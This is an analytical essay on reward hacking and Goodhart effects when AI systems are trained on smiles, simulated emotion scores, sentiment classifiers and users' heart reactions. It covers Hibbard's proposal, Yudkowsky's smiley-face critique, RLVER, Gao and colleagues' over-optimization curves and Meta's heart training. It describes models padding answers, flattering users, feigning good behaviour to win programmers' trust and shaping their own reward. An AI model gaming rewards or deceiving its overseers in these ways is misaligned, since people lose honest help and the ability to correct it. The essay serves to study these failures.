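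Scoring facial expressions makes this more likely. A pupil working through a hard problem may frown, and the Hangzhou school's hallway monitors counted "sour faces". A teacher could improve the results on the display with jokes and easy questions. Since the system listed inattentive pupils at the twentieth minute, she could also schedule something lively for the eighteenth minute.

A teacher who adjusts lessons in this way for her own use is part of the measuring system, and the failure is hers. If the head judges her by the score, she becomes one of the people measured, and the same jokes become an adversarial response. A Chinese newspaper cited by ARTICLE 19 claimed that the Hangzhou school could determine a teacher's popularity by comparing how many pupils looked happy in her lessons with how many did when another teacher taught the same class. Using the same pupils removes one source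 of unfairness, but not the difference between teaching drama and teaching calculus. The school's administrators told the Los Angeles Times that they had no immediate plans to use the data to evaluate teachers.

There is much less evidence that teachers changed lessons to raise scores than that pupils performed for the camera. Zhang Guanchao said that teachers at Hangzhou No. 11 had used the data to change their approach, but he gave no example showing whether the lessons got better or just looked better. One teacher there said that she sometimes glanced at the display and had never criticised a pupil because of it. The trial was short and had no stated consequences for staff, so teachers had little reason to tailor their lessons to the scores.

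They may have more reason now. *基于计算机视觉的课堂教学效果多元评价研究* (Lin and Chen, 2025) presents a camera system that assesses teaching effectiveness from pupils' behaviour, emotional state and attendance. Ni Mijing, an education official in Shanghai, had warned at a panel on the Hangzhou scheme that judging teachers with such technology would produce "data distortion". A school could check for this by giving classes a common test that their teachers had not seen. If one teacher's attention scores rose over a year while her pupils' results stayed level with those of similar classes, the school could suspect that her lessons had become better at holding pupils' gaze without teaching them more.

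## Smiles and simulated feelings as a reward for machines

Developers can also train a machine with people's smiles as its reward. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed such a reward to make superintelligent machines safe. Later experiments have been much more modest.

### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted future machines to love all humans unconditionally. He proposed that developers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as a source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy.

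He preferred this to laws for robots because laws are ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer" looking for loopholes. He also warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness. If five people rate their happiness at 8 and five at 2, the average is 5, and a machine could raise it to 8 by killing the unhappy five. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it.

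### Tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, thought the reward itself contained a loophole. In a 2006 draft chapter, he asked whether a superintelligence built this way would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a fuller version of the argument.

1. Developers train a classifier on pictures labelled as smiles or as other things, such as frowns, cats and boats.
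2. Many rules fit those labels equally well. "A smiling human face" and "anything shaped like a smiling face" give the same answer for every picture in the set.
3. The labels can't settle which rule the classifier learns, because that depends on how it generalises.
4. A machine that can build things molecule by molecule can make objects unlike anything in the pictures, including microscopic smiling faces.
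5. If the classifier counts these as smiles, they are a much cheaper source of reward than happy people, so a machine seeking as much reward as possible will make them in enormous numbers.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third step with a story about an American army project. A neural network trained to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks learned instead to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers had photographed the tanks in cloudy weather. He never found an original source for the story and says it may not be true.

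In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) replied that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from deciding which of them counts as a smile. Someone sorting artworks might say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. A superintelligence could likewise know that a molecular face is not a person and still receive a reward for making such faces.

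The second and third steps show that a classifier trained on labels could learn the wrong rule, but not that it probably will. Modern image classifiers usually cope well with new photographs. However, a strong optimizer searches for inputs that score highly instead of encountering them at random. Suppose a classifier wrongly gives its top score to one input in a million. That would hardly matter to someone sorting holiday photographs, but a machine that could examine a billion inputs would find about a thousand such errors and could produce whichever was easiest to produce. Hibbard's recogniser would have to withstand this search, which is a harder test than matching human accuracy on ordinary faces.

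### What a perfect smile detector would miss

Yudkowsky argues that rewarding a machine for smiles would fail even if its classifier recognised exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the design would seem to work. Once the machine was powerful enough, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies.

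The molecular faces are an extremal failure. The classifier was trained on ordinary pictures, and the machine produces inputs so unlike them that the classifier's scores no longer track human smiles. A better classifier would prevent this. The wired faces are a causal failure, because the machine produces human smiles without making anyone happier. The classifier already detects these smiles correctly, so improving its smile recognition would not help.

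Hibbard could fairly object that he proposed recognising happiness, not just smiles. A recogniser that also used voices and body language should detect that someone with a wired face was screaming. But these are outward signs too, and a sufficiently capable machine might also control them, perhaps with drugs. If the recogniser could measure happiness itself, the causal failure would disappear, leaving Hibbard's own problem of what a machine might do to raise average happiness.

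By 2006 Hibbard no longer proposed a fixed recogniser. In the email he quotes his 2004 design, in which one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. Another set learns how to act and is rewarded for that happiness. This would help with unfamiliar inputs, because people shown a molecular smiley could say it was not what they meant. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

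Human agreement is another metric that a powerful machine could manufacture. The 2004 design does give people a chance to correct the recogniser while the machine is too weak to manufacture agreement, but the value of that chance depends on how suddenly the machine becomes powerful. However, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that a machine that expected to control many more smiles later might behave well early on mainly to win its programmers' trust. The failure would then be adversarial, with the machine as the agent.

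The argument also assumes that a machine trained with a reward will then try to maximize that reward. Training could instead give it habits that earned smiles in the past, without giving it the goal of raising the classifier's output.

### Sketches that made viewers smile

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, tested learning from facial expressions on a small scale. They used Sketch RNN, a program that turns a list of 128 numbers into a line drawing of, say, a cat or a crab. Webcams recorded viewers as they looked at the drawings on a website, and software rated the strength of expressions such as amusement, contentment, sadness and concentration. The researchers compared each rating with the same viewer's average so that people with naturally stern faces would not distort the results.

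A pilot study tested whether the expressions showed what viewers thought of the drawings. Seven people viewed 30 sketches in total and rated the sketches' quality. The ratings correlated positively with contentment (.58) and amusement (.55), and negatively with concentration (−.58), which looks like frowning, and sadness (−.41). These figures are imprecise because there were so few sketches. If the 30 observations were independent, the true correlation for contentment could plausibly be anywhere from about .28 to .78.

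The training data came from 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches. One network learned to predict the reactions from the 128 numbers representing a sketch, and served as a reward model. Another learned to adjust those numbers to raise predicted amusement and contentment and lower predicted sadness and concentration.

Jaques and colleagues then compared the new drawings with those of the original program in double-blind tests, showing both kinds in random order. In the test of facial reactions, with 76 people and 536 sketches, all four expressions changed in the intended direction, but only the rise in amusement and the fall in sadness were statistically significant. Their p-values work out at about .02 and .045, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

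Viewers' choices provide much stronger evidence. Asked which of two sketches they preferred, 79 people chose the new program's 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or 62% to 38%. These choices were not part of the training signal, so they are a separate check on the goal of making drawings people like, and they show that raising the metric also advanced that goal.

The original program left plenty of room for improvement, since many of its rhinoceroses did not look like rhinoceroses and some were no better than scribbles. The new program also drew cats with larger, smiling faces, so viewers may have smiled partly in response to the smiles in the drawings.

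The smiles were noisy evidence of the drawings' quality. Viewers also smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings and at their own faces on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. A program with control over the website could have gotten more smiles by enlarging the webcam picture, but Sketch RNN could only change the lines it drew.

### Training on a simulated user's mood

Filming thousands of real people is slow, so some developers instead use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with a problem and reports how that person feels. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent used this method in *RLVER* to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to be more empathetic.

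Each simulated user had a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the model in training, the simulator updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 and wrote the user's next message. Conversations lasted up to ten turns, and the final emotion score, divided by 100, was the reward. Training used 500 scenarios, and testing used another 100.

The best version raised the average final score from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Other abilities changed little. Scores fell from 77.8 to 76.6 in mathematics and from 70.4 to 68.6 in following instructions, and rose from 26.7 to 28.0 in programming.

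Wang and colleagues call these emotion rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in the score through set reasoning steps. Checking those steps would confirm how the simulator reached its score, but not that a real person would feel better. The same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned what raises DeepSeek-V3's scores. With a stricter version of the simulator, the score was 59.6.

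The researchers checked for longer replies, a common form of reward gaming, and found that they did not explain the gains. Praise became much more frequent, as did attempts to understand the user's hidden intentions. Praise may be what a discouraged person needs, and one of the simulated users wanted sincere praise, but it may also be flattery. The emotion score would reward either if it cheered the user up.

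### Other judges and other tests

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) re-tested RLVER with three other language models as judges. The table gives scores for the original Qwen model, then the RLVER-trained model.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user's emotion score | 9.1 → 46.5 | 7.6 → 53.1 | 31.9 → 65.0 |
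| EQBench3 (role-play and analysis of conversations) | 42.5 → 44.2 | 43.4 → 44.0 | 32.1 → 32.0 |
| EMPA (empathy suited to the user's personality) | 15.4 → 26.1 | 16.0 → 14.7 | 23.0 → 19.2 |

RLVER still raised the model's score by 33 to 46 points on the kind of test it had trained for, so the model had not just learned to please one simulator. But it barely improved on EQBench3, and it improved clearly on EMPA under only one judge. The training seems to have taught it something useful but narrower than the rise from 13.3 to 79.2 suggests.

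Huang and colleagues also asked 15 people with psychology-related backgrounds to choose the best of three replies without knowing which model had written each. Their own method, CARE, uses human preferences to change the criteria for a good reply as the conversation develops. Participants chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6%, and that of MICA, another method trained with simulated users, 23.9%. They chose MICA and RLVER about equally often even though MICA had scored far higher on the simulated emotion test, by 79.0 to 46.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge. Choosing the best of three replies is a poor measure of the gap between the other two, but this result is a reason to doubt that large differences in simulated emotion mean large differences for people.

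*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between tests. Its method rewards each reply for reducing the simulated user's unmet needs. Training a larger model, Qwen3-32B, this way with EMPA's simulated users raised its score from 68.9 to 84.2 on EMPA, but only from 74.0 to 75.7 on EQ-Bench.

Results carried over better in *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whose simulator tracks how upset the user is and how willing they are to trust the model. On a scale where 0 means no change from the start of the conversation, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4. With a simulator not used in training, the score rose from −23.7 to +16.6, about 90% as much. The model's EQBench3 score also improved, from 73.5 to 80.1.

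The two simulators' rankings of 15 existing models correlated fairly well with people's rankings (.82 and .70). These models had not been trained against the simulators, so the agreement only shows how good the metric was before anyone optimised for it. Each simulator also favoured its own model. Qwen3-Max, for example, ranked itself third, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked it eleventh.

Some of EIBench's scenarios test whether a model can hold a boundary when a user pressures it. The scoring formula includes the user's feelings and trust but has no separate term for whether the model held the boundary. A model that gave in might therefore score well, unless the simulator's instructions prevented that.

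### When models find the loophole

Clear cases of gaming have appeared in related experiments. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that named the emotions in videos learned to list many emotion words, because each extra word gave it another chance to match the correct answer, so the researchers added a penalty for length. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot partly on a score for sounding human. When the reward model was trained on isolated sentences, it favoured replies that sounded human but did not fit the conversation, so they also trained it on whole conversations.

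In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), chatbots trained with a small language model as the judge used very long replies, repeated affirmation and excessive politeness. These tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude-4.5-Opus, which supports Hibbard's claim that a better recogniser would not be fooled. But the researchers did not train any chatbot against the stronger judge, so training had no opportunity to exploit its weaknesses.

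### Why mild optimization can help

A weak optimizer can make progress toward the real goal because the easiest ways to raise the score often also serve that goal. If a program draws scribbles, drawing a recognisable rhinoceros is an obvious way to get more smiles. Weak optimizers also have few other options. Sketch RNN can't touch a viewer's face, and a chatbot can only write text.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could change with power. In this example, pleasing people takes one unit of effort per smile for the first ten smiles and five units for each one after that. Forcing smiles takes 1,000 units to set up and then 0.01 per smile. With 50 units, a machine can get 18 smiles by pleasing people and none by force. With 1,010 units, it can get 210 by pleasing people or 1,000 by force. If it maximizes smiles, it will behave well in every test up to 1,000 units and switch to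 force just above that.

Jaques and colleagues suggest that an AI motivated by people's expressions of satisfaction would be less likely to act against human interests. Their experiment supports this for a program that can only draw. The result doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he also expected a weak machine to earn its smiles by pleasing people. The cases of gaming don't confirm his argument either. They show that optimizers can find loopholes in a learned score, but the developers noticed the padded lists and incoherent replies and could change the training.

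More informative experiments would gradually give a machine more computing power and more ways to act, and would have the results judged by people whose reactions were not part of the reward. Researchers might then see the score begin to diverge from the goal, as Gao and colleagues did when they kept optimising against a reward model. With the invented figures above, though, they would see no warning until the machine had more than 1,000 units to use.

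## Language models trained to write positive text

Developers can push a language model hard towards cheerfulness without physically harming anyone, because it only produces text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt at OpenAI, where researchers trained GPT-2, one of the company's first language models, to continue passages of fiction with happier text.

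### Five thousand judgments of happiness

The model received a passage of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a collection of books and added 24 more. Paid labellers chose "the most positive and happy" of four continuations of the same passage. Their instructions were to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to reject sexually explicit or offensive text even if it was cheerful. A reward model then learned to predict their choices.

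Two labellers judging happiness picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time. A single judgment was therefore noisy, but the noise partly cancelled out over thousands of judgments.

Labellers preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 judgments to the original model's for 88% of 1,024 test passages. (The paper's introduction gives 86%, but its results list that figure for a separate task, vivid description.) They preferred a model trained on 20,000 judgments to the one trained on 5,000 by only 52% to 48%.

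Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on sentiment scores from a classifier trained to distinguish positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labellers preferred the model trained on human judgments to this one for 77% of passages. The classifier was probably a poor measure of the goal even before the model was trained on its scores, because praise in a product review differs from happiness in a novel.

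The published samples show that the human-trained model had learned to add smiles. In one passage, visitors walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model's three continuations are ordinary exchanges at the desk. In the human-trained model's continuations, the constable turned "with a smile" in one, "smiled as he saw them" in another, and "smiled at them and waved them in" in the third. These are only three samples from one passage, but adding a smile is an easy way to make 24 tokens of fiction happier.

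The 88% came from the same pool of labellers whose choices had trained the reward model, so it shows that the training produced text they liked, but not that they were judging what the researchers cared about. In another task in the same paper, labellers preferred a model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model mostly copied whole sentences, and the researchers suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

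### The penalty for drifting

Labellers judged only happiness, while the goal was happy text that also made sense and followed from the passage. For the rest, Ziegler and colleagues relied on a penalty:

reward = score − k × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training writes a given continuation, p_old is the probability that the original model writes it, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is about 3k for a continuation that has become 20 times as likely. The average of the logarithm over the new model's output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures in nats how far the new model has moved from the original. The penalty also protects against the extremal effect, because the reward model learned from the original model's writing and is less reliable on text unlike it.

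The researchers adjusted k during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats, which still allows the model to differ greatly from the original. For example, a model would reach 10 nats if it wrote only a set of texts that made up 1 in 22,000 of the original model's outputs, and kept their relative proportions the same.

In the sentiment task, the reward model seems to have remained reliable within this limit. Ziegler and colleagues collected fresh judgments on the language model's output as training went on, which should help if the reward model is failing on unfamiliar text. Labellers split 50–50 between the results with and without these fresh judgments.

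### A reversed sign

During one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals presumably cancelled out for the penalty, because the model kept writing natural language while training pushed it towards the lowest scores.

Sexually explicit text, not sad stories, got the lowest scores, because labellers had been told to reject it. The model was being rewarded for low scores and soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage it was continuing. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. They suggested letting labellers stop a run, as Toyota's workers can halt a production line by pulling a cord.

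The model was mistakenly trained to lower the score. The score had not become a worse measure, so this was not a Goodhart effect. But the mistake showed that the score combined happiness with inoffensiveness, and that offensiveness counted for more at the bottom of the scale. Nobody would have noticed that from a model trained to raise the score.

### Every story ends in a wedding

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, relates another account from OpenAI, told by Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors. OpenAI had accidentally over-optimized a model against a reward model for positive sentiment, pushing it too far in the intended direction. Whatever the prompt, the model's story ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

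This is a second-hand recollection, which the post introduces with "something like this", and it includes no samples or training settings. Christiano said the team had tested only prompts from fiction and that, as far as he knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. The fiction prompts would fit the 2019 project, but the post does not say whether the model came from it.

Better-documented cases make the story plausible. The post also discusses samples that OpenAI published with a 2020 paper on summarisation. The model that produced them had likewise been trained too long against a reward model, and its summaries followed a single template with recurring misspellings such as "postponees".

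The proposed explanation for the weddings is that a weak classifier gave them a higher probability of being positive than other happy events. For example, it might give a story that ends in a wedding a 99.9% chance of being positive, and a story that ends in a reunion or a new job 98%. A reader would hardly care about this difference, but if the reward is the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), as it was for the Amazon classifier, the wedding scores about 7 and the other endings about 4.

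Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the best possible model under their penalty. It writes each text with a probability proportional to p_old × e^(score/k). Suppose the original model ends one story in 1,000 with a wedding and 10% with some other happy event, and that all remaining endings score 0. The best model then depends on the penalty as follows:

| Strength of the penalty, k | Weddings | Other happy endings | Remaining endings | Divergence in nats |
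|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 73% | 12% | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% | 5.49 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | almost none | 6.90 |

With a strong penalty, the model mostly writes various happy endings. As the penalty weakens, the small difference in the classifier's confidence increasingly determines which endings it writes. A model that writes only weddings diverges by just 6.9 nats, so a limit of 10 nats would allow it. In this example, the limit would prevent an all-wedding model only if the original wrote weddings in fewer than one in 22,000 stories.

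The reward model also scores each story separately, so a thousand stories in a row about wedding parties all receive full marks. New human judgments would not necessarily fix this, because a labeller who sees four continuations that all end in weddings can only choose the happiest of the four.

How badly the score failed depends on what OpenAI wanted. A wedding party would be a reasonable result if the goal was only happy text, but if the goal was a happier version of the story in the prompt, the score had stopped tracking it. Preferring weddings to other happy events is an extremal failure, because the classifier's ranking of very positive texts mattered little until training pushed the model to the top of the scale. The section break looks like a causal failure, since the model raised the score by abandoning the story it was supposed to improve.

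*Mysteries of mode collapse* suggests that the section break could be an example of power-seeking, because it freed the model from the constraints of the earlier text. A simpler explanation is that novels contain section breaks, and a break was the shortest route from that story to a wedding. The post predicts that further training would produce more breaks, especially after prompts with no natural path to a wedding, but that result would fit both explanations.

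### The curve of over-optimization

The wedding account has no measurements, so it can't show when more training stopped helping. Gao and colleagues measured that turning point in the experiment described earlier, in which they optimised against small reward models and judged the results with a large "gold" one. They plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, the curve was

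R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the initial slope of the best-of-n curve, and β sets how strongly further optimization bends either curve down. Both depend on the reward model. Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

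For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that a given answer beats. Keeping the best of n makes such an answer n × u^(n−1) times as common as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the answers kept gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

as long as there are no ties. This is about 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

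With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gold score is α²/(4β) = 1. In the last column of the table, the smaller reward model's own score is assumed to rise by 1.4 for each unit of d.

| Answers to choose from, n | Divergence | d | Gold score | Smaller model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.12 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.80 |
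| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 3.40 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 4.43 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers would work barely better than choosing from four, even though the score used for choosing would be four times as high. A developer who saw only the last column would have no reason to stop at 147.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the results well, which is stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards would have been.

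For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are also invented values, the peak is 1.36, at d ≈ 2.72 (7.4 nats). The formula can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope becomes infinite there.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling can't be compared by divergence, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further for the same gain. The 10 nats in the 2019 sentiment experiment are therefore much weaker pressure than choosing the best of 60,000 samples. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by the smaller model's score instead, they looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

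In this experiment, penalizing drift did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as stopping it sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might change this result.

### How the curve divides among the four effects

Gao and colleagues treat the difference between α in the formula and the slope of the smaller model's score as a regressional effect, and the β term as mostly extremal. A causal effect would look much like the regressional one on the curve, so the experiment can't separate those two.

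In the invented example, the smaller model's slope is 1.4 and α is 1, so the regressional part of the gap between the two scores is 0.4d and the extremal part is 0.25d². The regressional part makes up two-thirds of the gap at n = 4 but only one-third at n = 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain why the gold score falls. With such errors, higher scorers would still be better on average, as with the hotel's applicants, so the curve would rise too slowly but never turn down. The fall must come from another effect or a different kind of error, such as one with heavy tails.

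The division also suggests what retraining the reward model can repair. Suppose developers divide a reinforcement-learning run into m equal stages and collect new judgments before each one. If α and β stay the same and the stage distances add up to d, the gold score rises by βd log m. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, using four stages instead of one raises the score from 1.2 to 4. Fresh judgments of the same quality leave the regressional effect in place, so none of this gain comes from reducing it.

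The formula has no term for the adversarial effect, because Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate the reward model.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Later work has not removed the curve. Lambert calls over-optimization "fundamental and unavoidable" when a learned model supplies the reward, though he lists ways to reduce it, such as combining several reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. It also cites work from 2024 that found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

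Researchers still use positive sentiment to test new training methods. In *PITA* (2025), a language model receives the first 60 tokens of a film review and has to complete the review as positively as possible. One review calls its film "muddled and overly long". PITA's method turned it positive, which the task counts as a success even though the critic disliked the film. The same classifier defines the reward and produces the reported result, so the test measures how well a method raises the score, not whether people would find the reviews happy or sensible.

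Modern reward models score text in ways that could produce something like the wedding parties. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score single tokens as answers to a request for the greatest thing ever. Positive words scored higher than negative ones, as expected, but in eight of the models the score also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. If that also holds for whole texts, strong optimization would reach texts that readers consider equally happy but that differ greatly in reward.

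*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how preference models respond to individual features of an answer, such as its length, its use of jargon or its agreement with the user, by varying one feature at a time. Across the features, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. Because the experiment changed the features directly, the result shows that the models respond to those features and not just to quality that goes with them. The paper's remedy is to add training examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature is labeled as worse.

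The adversarial effect is also less remote than it was in 2022. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied models whose better answers also tended to contain certain keywords. Human judges preferred those answers, the reward model learned to favour the keywords, and further training made them more common. A model that writes the answers people compare can therefore influence the reward later used to train it. The experiment demonstrates this mechanism but does not show that any commercial model has used it.

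### When preference training removes emotion

A reward for positive sentiment makes text more cheerful, but a reward for general quality may make it less emotional. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two language models with seven to eight billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then measured how widely the summaries' sentiment scores varied. They report that reinforcement learning from human preferences reduced the variance by 30% to 40%, and direct training on preferences by 25% to 30%. Three annotators who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the trained model's versions more neutral.

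They attribute 82% of the pressure against emotional words to the penalty for drifting. Their own results make this hard to accept. The variance fell from 0.210 before reinforcement learning to 0.184 with a weak penalty, 0.121 with a medium one and 0.073 with a strong one. The penalty pulls a model back towards its starting point, so a stronger penalty should have kept the variance closer to 0.210.

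An earlier preprint by the same group, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), reports a similar loss of emotion in eight languages but attributes 62% of the suppression to the penalty. The two papers use the same kinds of models and data, so they are not independent tests. Their evidence that summaries became more neutral is stronger than their evidence about why, and other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before either paper could support firm conclusions.

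If the finding holds, it matters to anyone who calculates sentiment scores from text that a language model has processed. Suppose a retailer has a model summarise customer complaints and then scores the summaries. Switching to a model with more preference training could make customers appear calmer, even if they were as angry as before. The retailer could check by also scoring a sample of the original complaints.

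## Heart reactions and thumbs-up as training signals

OpenAI paid people to judge how happy GPT-2's stories were. A company with a popular chatbot can get judgments for free, because its users already mark replies they like with a heart or thumbs-up. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on such reactions.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used heart reactions to train Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant. The team trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then trained the assistant to write replies that the reward model scored highly. Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities, so the team hoped that hearts would bring the assistant closer to what users want. They treat a heart as a practical proxy for satisfaction, not a direct measure of it.

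### Why Meta chose hearts

A user gives a heart by holding a finger on a reply and picking the emoji. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, but Meta has so many users that the training set still contained 100,000 replies with hearts, along with 900,000 without. A heart has a clear meaning, but a missing heart is much weaker evidence because most people who like a reply don't bother to react.

Han and colleagues also wanted a signal that correlated with long-term satisfaction, and they used retention as a proxy for it. They counted users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day replies that a user gave a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These estimates control for how many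 prompts users sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

The correlation between hearts and retention is weaker support for training on hearts than it looks. A user who likes the assistant on the first day will probably both give hearts and come back, so early enthusiasm may cause both. Persuading that user to give one more heart would not necessarily make them more likely to return.

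The link is also small at realistic heart rates. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate, and the most strongly trained assistant, described below, raised the rate by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, and every user's share of hearts rose by that much, the odds of retention would rise by about 0.02%. If half of all users would have been retained anyway, about 54 more users in a million would stay.

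### Three weights and a million prompts

Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, the heart model scored the first higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained for hearts, its average score correlated 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in live tests. But the model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because users seldom give hearts to refusals. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

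They therefore combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The assistant wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which produced three assistants otherwise trained alike.

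Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three, with at least a million prompts in each group.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
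| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | | roughly halved | roughly halved |

The 28% rise is solid, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The interval for the 9.7% rise is about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned users rather than prompts and one enthusiastic user can give dozens of hearts. If this increased the variance by half, the p-value for the 9.7% rise would go from .034 to about .08, but the 28% rise would still be highly significant.

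The heart model's average score rose by about 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one. These scores are only roughly comparable with the real heart rate, because the training set contained a hundred times the usual share of hearts. But both figures lie inside the confidence intervals for the real increases, so the reward model was still predicting hearts, and there is no sign of the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues found. Any failure would therefore lie in the step from hearts to what Meta or its users wanted.

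### How much helpfulness fell

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These are changes in the helpfulness model's score on a fixed set of prompts, not in users' ratings. The percentages have no clear meaning because only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would leave the model's preferences unchanged but reduce the 16% loss to about 2%.

At the higher heart weight, the average score fell by 0.25. If a typical reply lost that much, the helpfulness model's formula for turning score differences into preferences predicts that annotators would prefer it to the original assistant's reply 44% of the time, instead of 50%. At the lower weight, the figure is 48%. By this measure, the higher weight did moderate damage and the lower weight did very little.

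### Saying goodbye

The oddest change was in how the assistant ended its replies. In one published example, a user greets the assistant, which replies that it was nice chatting and wishes him a wonderful day. In another, a user repeatedly types gibberish and the assistant says "bye" every time.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Han and colleagues explain that users tend to give a heart as a closing note. The end of a pleasant chat prompts both the assistant's goodbye and the user's heart, so the two go together even if users aren't rewarding the goodbye itself.

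This could double the rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each chat has seven replies, and the last gets a heart 0.4% of the time and each of the other six 0.05%. The average is then 0.1%. If three in seven goodbyes come in the last reply and the rest come earlier, goodbyes get hearts 0.2% of the time, twice the average, even though the word "bye" has no effect on whether a reply gets a heart.

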